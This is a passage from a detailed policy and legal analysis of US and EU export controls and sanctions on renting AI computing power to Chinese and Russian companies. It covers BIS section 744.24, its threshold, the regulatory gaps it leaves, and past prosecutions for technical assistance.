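None of these conditions concerns weapons. The EU rules on technical assistance and brokering, and the American rules on US persons, depend on a forbidden purpose, so they don't cover an ordinary chatbot. Section 744.24 depends on the size of the cluster and the location of the customer's headquarters. BIS justified this by what the computing power could do, such as train models that help to develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage, and it mentioned running models as well as training them. The section therefore also covers a Chinese company that serves a finished chatbot to Indonesian users from 1,000 rented H100s.

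The rule depends only on where the customer is headquartered, wherever the data centre is. Johnson misreads it as restricting data centres in countries under an American arms embargo. It covers ByteDance's rental in Norway, but a German company with no Chinese parent can rent any number of chips in Malaysia without triggering section 744.24.

The words "direct or indirect" cover access through resellers. If a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners contracts for 1,000 chips and passes the capacity on to a firm in Shanghai, the data centre operator is giving the Shanghai firm indirect access. The operator needs a licence only if it knows this, but knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them.

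The licence requirement depends on what the data centre as a whole does. Under BIS's wording, once a data centre in Norway provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, a supplier needs a licence even for chips that will serve the data centre's German customers. One large Chinese customer can therefore complicate the supply of chips to the whole data centre. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

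BIS also removed an exemption that re-exporters might have used. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is normally outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25%. Section 744.24 removes this exemption for a foreign-made product containing the chips if anyone in the supply chain knows about the forbidden use. The change probably matters little for a single AI server, where the chips make up much of the price, but it could matter for a prefabricated data centre sold with its buildings, cooling and power supply.

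The rule has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, posts or videos that a user sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large recommender systems, so the exception could benefit them greatly. It will also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can rank videos in the daytime and train a language model overnight, and an operator that rents out bare machines may not know which they are doing.

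BIS will decide applications case by case, so a licence is possible. Existing policy on sales may make refusals hard to justify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the American policy of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, saying it creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and more memory. If BIS lets a Chinese company buy H200s, it will have some trouble explaining why the same company may not rent H100s in Malaysia, where the operator can still turn them off.

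### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is 95 servers of eight chips each, which would cost about $23 million at the price in Speedmatrix's H100 order. A few racks of newer chips would reach the threshold. A GB300 performs 2.5 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is at least 40,000 and 300 of them are enough. The EAR use whichever bit length gives the highest score, so the number needed is probably lower.

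The known deals are far above the threshold. The table uses 16-bit speeds and assumes that the chips in Oracle's deal are no faster than H100s, since reports of the deal do not name the chip model.

| Rental | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in the Malaysian example | 15.8 million | 1.3 |
| ByteDance, 2,304 B200s in Norway | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, about 6,000 GB300s planned in Indonesia | 240 million | 20 |
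| Apex, 44,820 petaflops from Megaspeed | 717 million | 60 |
| Tencent, 100,000 chips from Oracle | 1.6 billion | 130 |

How good a model could a customer train just below the threshold? In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of this, as in the Malaysian example, a year of computing comes to:

7.5 × 10^17 operations per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

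A cluster of this size could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. It would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the old American reporting threshold. A customer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can get up to twice as many operations from the same chips, because an 8-bit operation counts half as much toward TPP as a 16-bit one.

The threshold's main weakness is that TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,000 for a day exceeds it, although the first gets about 270 times as much computing. BIS could have set a limit in total operations, but a supplier would find that harder to apply. It can count the chips when it ships them, but it doesn't know how long each customer will use them.

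It is also unclear whose computing counts towards the total. In one passage BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" with headquarters in a D:5 country, and in others to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. If BIS adds their computing together, they exceed the threshold, though each is well below it separately and none could train a large model quickly. An operator would be prudent to use the combined total. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be major subjects of the public comments.

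BIS anticipated that operators might spread a customer's chips over several buildings, so the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them pool their machines, divide up the work and keep copies of the same data, so that they function as one. Two sites with 500 H100s each would count as one if the operator ran them as a single cloud. They might not if two unrelated companies owned them and the customer connected them itself. Splitting the chips this way would slow down one large training run, because data moves more slowly between buildings than within them, but it would make very little difference to serving a chatbot or running many small experiments.

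### How a new customer becomes a transfer

The Malaysian operator's chips arrived before the deal, so a licence requirement for shipments cannot by itself stop the operator. The rule covers the operator through in-country transfers, which the EAR defines as changes of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

The rule relies on a change of end use. If an operator used to run its chips for a Malaysian bank and now runs them for a company with headquarters in China, the operator remains the end user but the end use has changed. Morrison Foerster describes this as a change from a permitted end use to providing access above the threshold. BIS could have declared that the customer becomes the chips' new end user, but that would have been hard to reconcile with its advisory opinions, in which it told cloud companies that their customers receive no item. The licence requirement falls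 on the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", whether or not that party was involved in the original sale, so a company that bought its H100s second-hand has the same obligation.

This is the most important legal step in the rule. It lets BIS control the use of chips held by a foreign company with no American staff, long after their export, without claiming that a rental is an export.

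BIS's argument is a little strained, because nobody hands anything over. The same company runs the same machines in the same racks, and only a contract has changed. But the definition of in-country transfer covers a change of either end use or end user, so BIS does not need to identify a recipient. Its position seems defensible, and better than treating the customer as the new holder of the chips.

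The approach also strengthens an argument that BIS only hinted at in its May 2025 policy statement. If serving a Chinese company is a new end use, so is designing missiles for one. An operator that knowingly switched even 100 H100s to a missile project could therefore need a licence under the EAR's older weapons controls, which have no TPP threshold.

Timing could be a problem for enforcement. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies when the person has knowledge "at the time of the transaction". If an operator finds out in the third week of service that its Singaporean customer belongs to a Chinese group, the change of use happened before the operator knew. BIS might answer that each further day of service is a new use, but that would bring the rule very close to regulating the service itself.

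### Data centres that already serve Chinese companies

Data centres that were providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". A 90-day training run that began the day before the rule took effect can therefore finish without a licence.

Oddly, the threat is about future exports and not about penalties. This is probably because the same operator at these data centres is using the same chips for the same customers as when the rule took effect, so there is no new export or transfer for a licence to authorise. BIS can still make it hard for the operator to get more chips. That is a serious threat to a company like Nscale, which is still expanding, but a weaker one to a company with a single finished data centre. This provision is also the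 closest the rule comes to licensing a service, because the operator would get permission to keep serving a customer.

Morrison Foerster writes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had given Chinese companies remote access. Whether those earlier rentals were legal probably depends on the meaning of the word "for". BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It describes these as chips "for" entities headquartered in China. If a chip that a Malaysian operator bought to rent to Tencent was "for" Tencent, its export needed a licence all along.

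That reading is weak for ordinary rentals. When BIS introduced the 2023 requirement, it said in the same document that it was still evaluating what to do about cloud access, which would have been strange if the requirement already restricted such access. BIS also describes section 744.24 as a "new control", though also as "a logical extension" of the old ones. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), writes that before the rule, American export controls did not bar data centres from giving this kind of access. The government would have a better case where an operator bought specific machines for one Chinese customer that had paid a deposit on them, because such a customer is not very different from a buyer.

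In its May guidance, BIS wrote that "bona fide" data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". Any operator whose chips arrived without a licence that BIS now thinks was necessary needs to know whether the November rule counts as that notice.

### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to a reporting requirement. Stan says the companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster says the duty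 to report falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

The exemption does not cover section 744.24. Oracle can bring chips into Malaysia for an American customer without a licence, but a supplier needs one if it knows Oracle will rent the chips to Tencent.

The five-country requirement also covers transfers within those countries, but the sensible reading is that a change of customer counts as a transfer only when it takes the data centre over the threshold in section 744.24 or involves some other forbidden use. If every new customer changed a chip's end use, a Malaysian operator would need a licence each time it replaced one local customer with another, even for a single server. BIS can hardly have intended this, since the threshold would then be pointless in Malaysia.

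In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The repeal removed model weights from the American control list. A Chinese customer can therefore download its finished weights from Malaysia without American list controls applying to them, so the government would have to intervene before or during training. The old entry would not have covered the weights from the Malaysian run anyway, because it applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

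### Chips and clusters outside the rule

**Chips in the United States** are the largest omission. BIS wrote that section 744.24 applies to data centres "wherever located", but supplying a data centre in Virginia involves no export, re-export or in-country transfer, so there is nothing to license. The same is true of chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan, because a re-export goes from one foreign country to another. In principle, Oracle could move Tencent's lease from South-East Asia to Texas without a licence under this rule, although the political risk would be considerable. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over such rentals.

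This outcome is hard to justify on security grounds, since a training run produces the same weights in Texas as in Malaysia. One argument for it is that American agencies can inspect a data centre in Texas, shut it down or order it to hand over records, while in Malaysia they depend on the local government and the operator.

**Chips outside the EAR** are a smaller gap for now. The EAR cover American chips and many that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced chips. The EAR therefore cover Nvidia's chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. A Chinese-designed chip could be outside the EAR if it was made without relevant American technology. Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba's chief executive called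 its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China and that the company plans large data centres at home and abroad. If Alibaba fills a Malaysian data centre with chips outside the EAR, section 744.24 will not apply to those chips.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will move some of the money they had set aside for Nvidia chips and rented computing in 2027 to Chinese alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). This could mean the rule is working, since the companies presumably preferred Nvidia's chips. The shift also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, which will make any future American control on chips less effective.

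**Renting a cluster below the threshold** is the easiest way for a customer like the one in Malaysia to avoid the rule. If it rents 750 H100s instead of 1,000, it needs no licence, and the run takes 120 days instead of 90. The threshold is a much greater obstacle for developers of the largest models, because a run of 10^26 operations on 750 chips would take longer than the chips are likely to last.

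### The Malaysian deal under section 744.24

The 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold by about a third, and the customer has its headquarters in China. If the data centre was not already serving Chinese companies on this scale, the deal changes the chips' end use and the operator needs a licence before the run starts. The same applies to the chatbot and weapons variants. The table shows how small changes to the deal affect the result. It covers only section 744.24 and assumes that the operator knows who the customer is.

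| Version of the deal | Licence under section 744.24 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s that previously served Malaysian customers | Required before the run starts |
| 1,000 H100s that served Chinese companies before the rule came out | Required by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| 1,000 H100s, through the Dutch reseller | Same as for a direct rental |
| 1,000 H100s, for a Chinese retailer's recommender system | Not required |
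| 750 H100s for 120 days | Not required |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Not required |
| 1,000 chips in Malaysia that are outside the EAR | Not required |

The model's purpose would still affect BIS's decision on an application. If the operator got a licence for a chatbot and found out on day 60 that the customer was designing weapons, it could not rely on the licence to finish the run, because a BIS licence authorises only the transaction described in the application. Without a licensing requirement, BIS would have had no application on file, and the Malaysian operator, which is not a US person, might have had no clear duty to stop.

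The Dutch reseller and the American engineer do not need licences of their own, unless BIS regards the reseller as the party making the transfer. They still have a reason to ask whether the operator has one, because a general provision of the EAR bars anyone from financing, using, storing or servicing an item if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. If the engineer knows that the operator skipped a required licence, keeping the chips running for the customer could be a violation. This provision is the main way a rule about chips reaches people who only provide services.

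### Does the 2009 position survive?

Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows, but does not entirely overturn, BIS's position that computing power is a service outside the EAR. That seems right. A foreign customer still receives no item when it logs in to a data centre. A Chinese company can still rent 500 H100s in Malaysia, and a German company can rent 50,000, without section 744.24 applying. BIS kept the principle but attached a condition to the supply and use of the hardware, much as it once barred nationals of certain countries from using exported computers over a network.

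BIS probably had to license the chip, because a rule that licensed rentals directly would have had a weaker legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act. Licensing the chip also meant that the rule did not depend on the operator's nationality, a dependence that is the main limit on section 744.6.

The disadvantages show up once the chips are installed. A licence for a rental could have start and end dates, and an operator would apply again for the next customer. Under section 744.24, the legal event is a change in the data centre's use. If an operator lawfully serves one large Chinese customer and then replaces it with another, perhaps the end use has not changed again on a literal reading, since the data centre is still providing significant computing power to a Chinese company. BIS can deal with this by naming the permitted customers in each licence, but only if the operator has applied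 for one.

BIS does not appear to have published guidance on these questions by early December 2026. In response to the uncertainty, banks and funds have slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total face delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, though there are no reports of cancelled deals. Banks are also demanding export-control clauses before they lend. Their caution makes sense because the rule bans knowingly financing items involved in a violation. An operator may therefore have to satisfy its bank about its Chinese customers well before BIS asks about them.

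## Which sanctions already restrict the sale of computing services?

Since 25 November 2025, EU companies have been banned from renting AI chips to companies established in Russia, even for training an ordinary chatbot. The ban does not depend on a control list, a weapons use or the size of the cluster. American sanctions on Russia are narrower, banning technical help and some business software delivered over the internet, but probably not the rental of bare machines. The EU and the United States have both defined computing services in law and banned the sale of some of them, but only to a country they were already trying to isolate.

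### Restricting a customer instead of an item

A sanction restricts dealings with a named country, government, company or person. It is meant to weaken or put pressure on that target, and withholding any valuable service can help, so a government can ban accountancy for Russian companies without arguing that accountancy is dangerous. Most export controls, by contrast, exist to keep dangerous things from people who might misuse them, so the need for a licence depends on the item or its use.

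Sanctions also rest on broader legal powers than export controls do. President Biden issued Executive Order 14071 in April 2022 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for American sanctions on Russia. The order lets the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the State Department, ban the supply to Russia of "any category of services" (OFAC, *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination*, 2024). BIS has no comparable power over services. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that runs American sanctions, banned a whole group of computing services in a two-page document, while BIS's restriction on one kind of rental, imposed through the supply of chips, took 132 pages.

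### How the EU ban developed

*Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014) is the EU's main sanctions law on Russian trade. It uses the same list of dual-use items as the EU's export controls, Annex I of the 2021 Regulation. Article 2 bans exports of these items to Russia, along with related technical assistance, brokering and "other services". Until February 2022 the ban applied only to military users and uses, but it now covers civilian ones too.

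Article 2 is therefore much stricter than Article 8 of the dual-use Regulation, which requires a link to weapons or certain military uses. Because Article 2 also covers "other services", it matters less whether renting out a chip counts as technical assistance. An authority could argue that renting a chip to a company in Moscow is a service related to the chip's use, but it would still have to show that the chip was on one of the EU's lists.

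Article 5n does not require a listed item at all. Its first bans, on professional services for the Russian government and Russian companies, date from June 2022, according to Mondaq's *Provision of Services to Russian Entities Under Article 5n*. In October 2025 the EU added computing. The wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2032* (2025), the political decision behind the change to Article 5n, and covers two kinds of service:

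- access to AI models, or to platforms for their "training, fine-tuning and inference";
- high-performance computing, which expressly includes access to "graphic processing unit-accelerated computing", and quantum computing.

The Council restricted these services because, it said, they help to enhance Russia's technological capabilities. It did not define high-performance computing or set a threshold. The European Commission's guidance of 22 January 2026, summarised in the *EU Sanctions Update* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, gives examples including computing clusters and time-sharing on supercomputers. The ban on AI services covers language models and image generators, whether customers use them through a cloud platform or through an interface that connects to their own programs.

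Squire Patton Boggs concludes that the guidance confirms a ban on "large-scale computational capacity". The Council's wording seems broader. Someone who rents a single H100 has access to GPU-accelerated computing, so a cautious provider would refuse that customer too.

The EU also bans brokering, technical assistance and financing related to these services. Sanctions law has its own definition of brokering, which in a related sanctions regulation includes arranging the supply of "financial and technical services" between two foreign countries. That definition would cover a reseller of computing power, but Article 6 of the dual-use Regulation probably does not.

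### Who may still buy computing from the EU

The ban covers services to the Russian government and to organisations established in Russia. It does not cover services to individuals, so a developer in Moscow can still rent a GPU for personal use. The omission looks deliberate, because the Council's ban on crypto-asset services in the same Decision does cover Russian nationals and residents.

National authorities can permit exceptions on certain grounds. The most relevant to a compute provider are:

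- humanitarian purposes, and the continuous operation of systems critical to health, safety or the environment;
- the contribution of Russian nationals to international open-source projects;
- the exclusive use of Russian subsidiaries of companies from the EU or partner countries;
- withdrawal from Russia, until the end of 2027 under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026).

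A commercial chatbot for a Russian company fits none of these grounds. A company that planned to publish its model's weights could apply under the open-source ground, but the authority would have to find that the computing was "strictly necessary" for Russian nationals' contribution to an international project.

The computing bans took effect 33 days after the Council adopted them, with no general extension for existing contracts. A 90-day training run that began on the day of adoption would have had to stop about a third of the way through. In November 2026, BIS allowed existing rentals a longer period of 90 days.

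The Council also required prior authorisation for providing the Russian government with any service not already banned. National authorities decide case by case. This licensing requirement applies directly to services and does not depend on a link to an item or a weapons use.

### The American ban of June 2024

On 12 June 2024 the Treasury issued OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024), which took effect on 12 September. It forbids US persons anywhere, and anyone supplying from the United States, to provide two groups of services to a person located in Russia:

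- IT consultancy and design, for any kind of software;
- IT support and "cloud-based services" for business-management software, such as accounting or customer databases, and for design and manufacturing software.

The ban was meant to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems, according to OFAC (2024), but it applies whether or not the customer is military. OFAC's examples of forbidden services include designing a Russian company's sales website and fixing its human-resources software.

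The determination has three exclusions. Americans may serve Russian companies that US persons own or control, and may provide services for winding down or selling a business in Russia that does not belong to Russians. They may also provide services for software that the Commerce Department authorises for export to Russia, or would authorise if the software came under its rules. OFAC's *What is covered by the exclusions under 3(i) and 3(ii)* (2024) explains that the software exclusion covers some software for the civilian subsidiaries of companies from the United States and partner countries. OFAC used the Commerce Department's export rules to decide which software services to allow, so that a company with permission to supply a program could also maintain it.

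The ban on "cloud-based services" applies only to the two kinds of software above, and OFAC describes the term as including the delivery of software over the internet. A Russian company that rents bare H100s to train a chatbot is buying neither kind. By contrast, OFAC's ban on quantum computing services to Russia, in force since October 2022, expressly covers related "infrastructure, web hosting, or data processing services", as quoted in Wiley's *Biden Administration Toughens Sanctions Export Controls*. In its rules on Cuba, OFAC uses "cloud-based services" for a list that includes virtual machines and infrastructure as a service, according to the commentary in *OFAC Cuba FAQ 785* (2024), but there the term describes services that Americans may supply to support internet communications. Because OFAC has used the same term for quite different services, a new law on compute would need its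 own definition.

Managed training is more likely to fall under the 2024 ban. IT design includes adapting existing software to a client's systems and writing the code for a custom application, which is probably what an American is doing when rewriting a Russian customer's training code. Replacing a failed module in the cluster is hardware support, which the ban covers only in connection with the two kinds of software.

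### Compliance and evasion

Software companies responded to the bans by cutting off Russian customers. In March 2024 Microsoft told Russian businesses that it would suspend some cloud products because of EU restrictions on business software. Notion, an American maker of note-taking and project management software, closed accounts linked to Russia in September 2024, three days before OFAC's ban took effect. Notion probably went further than it had to, since OFAC allows continued access to free, publicly available web applications.

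These companies had identifiable customers and a reputation to protect, so their compliance is weak evidence that small resellers comply too. There is also little public evidence on how much computing power the 2025 ban has denied to Russian companies.

Crypto-asset services offer a better guide to how customers might evade a ban on rented compute, because they too operate online and can move quickly. The EU sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in February 2025, and its business moved to other Russian companies. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506*, adopted in April 2026, the Council of the EU concluded that listing more exchanges individually would probably lead to new ones, so it banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia. In July, the Council reported that Russian banks and other customers were using platforms in third countries, and it created a power to ban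 dealings with all crypto providers in a listed country.

Evasion would be harder with large clusters, because it is much easier to reopen an exchange under another name than to build a data centre with 1,000 H100s. But if a regulator blocked one reseller in Kazakhstan, another could contract for the same chips within days. A control would therefore work better if it also bound the data centre's operator, as the American chip rule does.

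### The Malaysian deal with a Russian customer

Suppose the customer in the Malaysian deal is a Russian AI company whose staff log in from Moscow. The chips, the Dutch reseller and the American engineer are the same, and the model is an ordinary chatbot. The table also includes two cases in which a Dutch or American company rents out the chips itself. Suppose also that, in every case, nobody involved is individually under sanctions and no exception applies.

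| Who is involved | EU sanctions | OFAC's June 2024 determination |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator | Not bound | Not bound |
| Dutch reseller | Banned | Not bound |
| American engineer who tunes the run | Not bound | Probably banned |
| Dutch company, bare rental | Banned | Not bound |
| American company, bare rental | Not bound | Probably not covered |

The Dutch reseller, which needed no licence for a Chinese customer, is not allowed to arrange this deal at all. Moving its director to Kuala Lumpur would not avoid the ban, because EU sanctions bind EU citizens everywhere. They would also bind a French engineer who lives there and works for the Malaysian operator, although Article 8 of the dual-use Regulation would not apply to that engineer. An EU company could have a Malaysian subsidiary sign the contract, but Regulation 833/2014 requires the parent to use its "best efforts" to stop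 subsidiaries abroad from undermining the sanctions.

The table would be the same in the weapons variant. Discovering the model's purpose on day 60 would not change the position of the reseller or the engineer, because neither should have been involved on day 1.

Neither set of sanctions directly stops the Malaysian operator. But the operator needs a licence under section 744.24 of the EAR because Russia, like China, is a D:5 country. That section would not cover a deal for 750 H100s.

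American sanctions can still affect a smaller deal through the operator's bank. OFAC warns that foreign banks risk sanctions if they handle significant transactions involving Russia's "military-industrial base", which it defines to include anyone operating in the country's technology sector. A Russian AI company plausibly fits that description. A Malaysian bank that needs access to dollars may refuse the customer's payment, even though Malaysian law allows the rental.

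### Could the same approach work for China?

The EU's definition would transfer well. It covers both bare rental and managed platforms, while Article 8 and the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act each probably miss one of them. The provisions on brokering and financing would also be useful. But a law on trade with China would need a size threshold, because without one it would stop a university in Shanghai from renting a single GPU for a week.

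The definition of the customer would also have to change, because the Russian bans depend on where the customer is located or established, and Chinese companies often rent through subsidiaries in Singapore. Under OFAC's reading, an American may deliver design software to a Russian company's foreign subsidiary if the subsidiary has its own office, staff and business there and does not pass the software on. The same approach would allow ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary to rent chips for its own work. If engineers in Beijing ran the training, the service would reach China indirectly, but a regulator would have to prove who was using the machines. The headquarters test in section 744.24 avoids the need for that proof.

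Turning a ban into a licensing system is legally straightforward. OFAC regularly combines bans with general licences, which permit whole classes of transactions without an application. It could ban compute services for Chinese companies and issue a general licence for clusters below 12,000,000 TPP. Case-by-case authorisation is also possible, as in the EU's rule on services to the Russian government. The workload would be far greater with China, because many European companies want Chinese customers for their data centres, while few still want to sell services to the Russian government.

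Politics would be the main obstacle, particularly in Europe. EU sanctions need unanimity, and even for Russia, governments agreed on a "watered-down" package in July 2026 after weeks of negotiation, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2026). A member state that had a large cloud industry or feared Chinese retaliation could block a similar measure against China. The EU could avoid the veto by amending its dual-use Regulation, since trade laws normally need a qualified majority of member states and the Parliament's approval. It could borrow the definition from Article 5n, but would have to justify the control by the risks of the computing itself, as BIS did in November 2026.

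## What happened when controls on assistance were enforced?

Courts have sent people to prison for giving foreigners technical help, even when no goods changed hands. But such prosecutions are rare, and the best-documented ones were brought under nuclear, arms or sanctions law. Penalties under section 744.6 of the EAR or Article 8 of the EU Regulation, the provisions closest to a control on compute services, are very hard to find. The quickest result came without any prosecution, when employers withdrew American staff from Chinese chip plants in October 2022.

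### Nuclear help and defence services

Part 810 of the Energy Department's regulations covers help with foreign nuclear programmes. An American needs the Secretary of Energy's authorisation to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) abroad. The rule also covers work on civilian power reactors, because they make plutonium as they run. The department has authorised most such help in advance for a list of friendly countries, but help for China needs a specific authorisation.

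Part 810 is stricter than section 744.6 in a way that matters for compute, because it applies even when the assistance has no weapons purpose. An American needs permission to help a Chinese utility design a reactor, but not to help a Chinese company train a chatbot.

From 1997 to April 2016, Szuhsiung Ho, a naturalised American engineer also known as Allen Ho, broke the nuclear rule by recruiting American experts for China General Nuclear Power Company, a state-controlled reactor builder, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. He sought their help with small reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors inside the reactor core, and checking reactor-related computer codes. Ho signed contracts with the experts, and he and the company arranged their payments and their travel to China. The 2016 indictment also charged the Chinese company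 and Ho's own firm, according to the department's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International*.

Ho pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2017, so prosecutors never had to prove at trial what he knew. The court sentenced him to 24 months in prison and fined him $20,000. CNN (2017) described the prosecution as rare. Ho's offence consisted largely of finding and recruiting experts, much as a consultant might find computing capacity for a customer, which would probably not require a licence under the EU's brokering rules.

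The State Department's arms regulations require a licence for **defence services**, which include helping or training a foreign person to design, develop, maintain, operate or use a military item, whether in the United States or abroad. A company can apply for a technical assistance agreement, which covers several kinds of service to the parties that sign it, instead of a separate licence for each.

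The United Arab Emirates received hacking services under such agreements until early 2016, when it moved the work to a company without one. Lawfare identifies the American contractor as CyberPoint and its Emirati successor as DarkMatter. Three CyberPoint managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, moved to DarkMatter with the work. Baier and Adams had worked in American intelligence, and Gericke had served in the armed forces. All three admitted the facts under oath as part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021).

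Under CyberPoint's last agreement, signed in 2014, the Emirati government and its agency promised not to target Americans, and nobody could pass the services on to a third party without the State Department's consent. The managers then moved to DarkMatter, which had offered them more money, and carried on in the same building, on the same terminals, without a licence. Their unit built a system called Karma that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

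Karma contained attack code that the unit had bought from American companies. The later version of the code was part of a package that cost more than $1.3 million, and its seller told Baier that it was classified as EAR99, the category for items that need no licence for most destinations. In August 2019, more than three years after the unit started, the State Department concluded that helping foreigners to build and run the finished system was a defence service. If the seller was right, the American rules on services covered the work on Karma even though the rules on items barely covered the attack code.

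Prosecutors had written evidence that the men knew the rule. CyberPoint had trained them on the terms of its agreement, and in December 2015 and February 2016 it told them, orally and in writing, that they would need their own authorisation to continue at DarkMatter. The men never got legal advice to the contrary.

The penalty was still fairly mild. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges, which included computer fraud, after three years of good behaviour. The men paid $1,685,000 between them, equal to the minimum after-tax gains they admitted to. They also gave up their security clearances for life and promised never to work for Emirati security agencies again.

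A customer renting computing power could escape a strict licence in the same way. If an American provider's licence limited what a Chinese customer could train, the customer could move to an unlicensed foreign provider, which could then hire the American provider's engineers. The rule on assistance would bind those engineers but not their new employer.

The Emirati unit also used rented servers. It opened hundreds of accounts with American companies under invented or fraudulently obtained identities, ran anonymised servers around the world, and paid for much of this in cryptocurrency routed through services that hide its origin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the American providers of the accounts and hardware did not know what the unit was doing. A rule that depends on the provider's knowledge would not have applied to those accounts.

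### Advice to sanctioned countries

American sanctions on North Korea ban the export of any goods, services or technology without a licence from OFAC, so prosecutors don't have to connect the help to a weapon. Virgil Griffith, an American citizen, asked the State Department for permission to attend an April 2019 cryptocurrency conference in North Korea. The department refused, and Griffith went anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizen Who Conspired to Assist North Korea in Evading Sanctions Sentenced* says that he and others explained how the country could use cryptocurrency to launder money and evade sanctions, and that they answered questions from people whom Griffith understood to work for its government.

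Griffith then tried to recruit other Americans and to introduce North Korean contacts to other service providers. Because his travel request had been refused, it was difficult for him to argue that he did not know the trip was a problem. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and the court sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

In the closest European case, the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a former employee of the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison in July 2025 for computer intrusion and for giving technical assistance to Russia. Between January 2023 and August 2024, the engineer had used Google Drive, Telegram and Signal to send a contact in Russia files on how to set up chip production lines. The court convicted the engineer of sharing these files but not of carrying similar ones to Russia on USB sticks, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025).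 The court rejected the argument that the information was out of date, because even old know-how can help a country that is further behind.

The engineer had broken into both employers' systems to get the files, which is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025) reports that the court reduced the sentence to three years because there was no evidence of payment. That is still twice the 18 months that an appeal court in The Hague had imposed two months earlier on the manager of a company that sent dual-use electronics to Russia, mostly through the Maldives (Chambers, *Sanctions 2026*).

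Yvo Amar, a Dutch lawyer quoted in WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025), said that, to his knowledge, the case was the first in the Netherlands on digital exports of technical assistance. The judgment supports treating purely online help as technical assistance. It gives little guidance on renting out compute without expert help, because the case concerned instructions for making chips, a kind of expert help that the EU definition lists.

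Companies have faced smaller penalties relative to their business. A Dutch company that supplied goods and services for Russia's bridge to Crimea was fined €120,000 in November 2024, and an Amsterdam court later confiscated €1,013,956. The company had earned €2,711,085 in breach of sanctions, but the court let it deduct some costs, including staff time and insurance. If courts treated compute rental the same way, a provider might deduct what it spent on electricity and chips, which make up much of the rental price. It would then lose little more than its profit, plus any fine.

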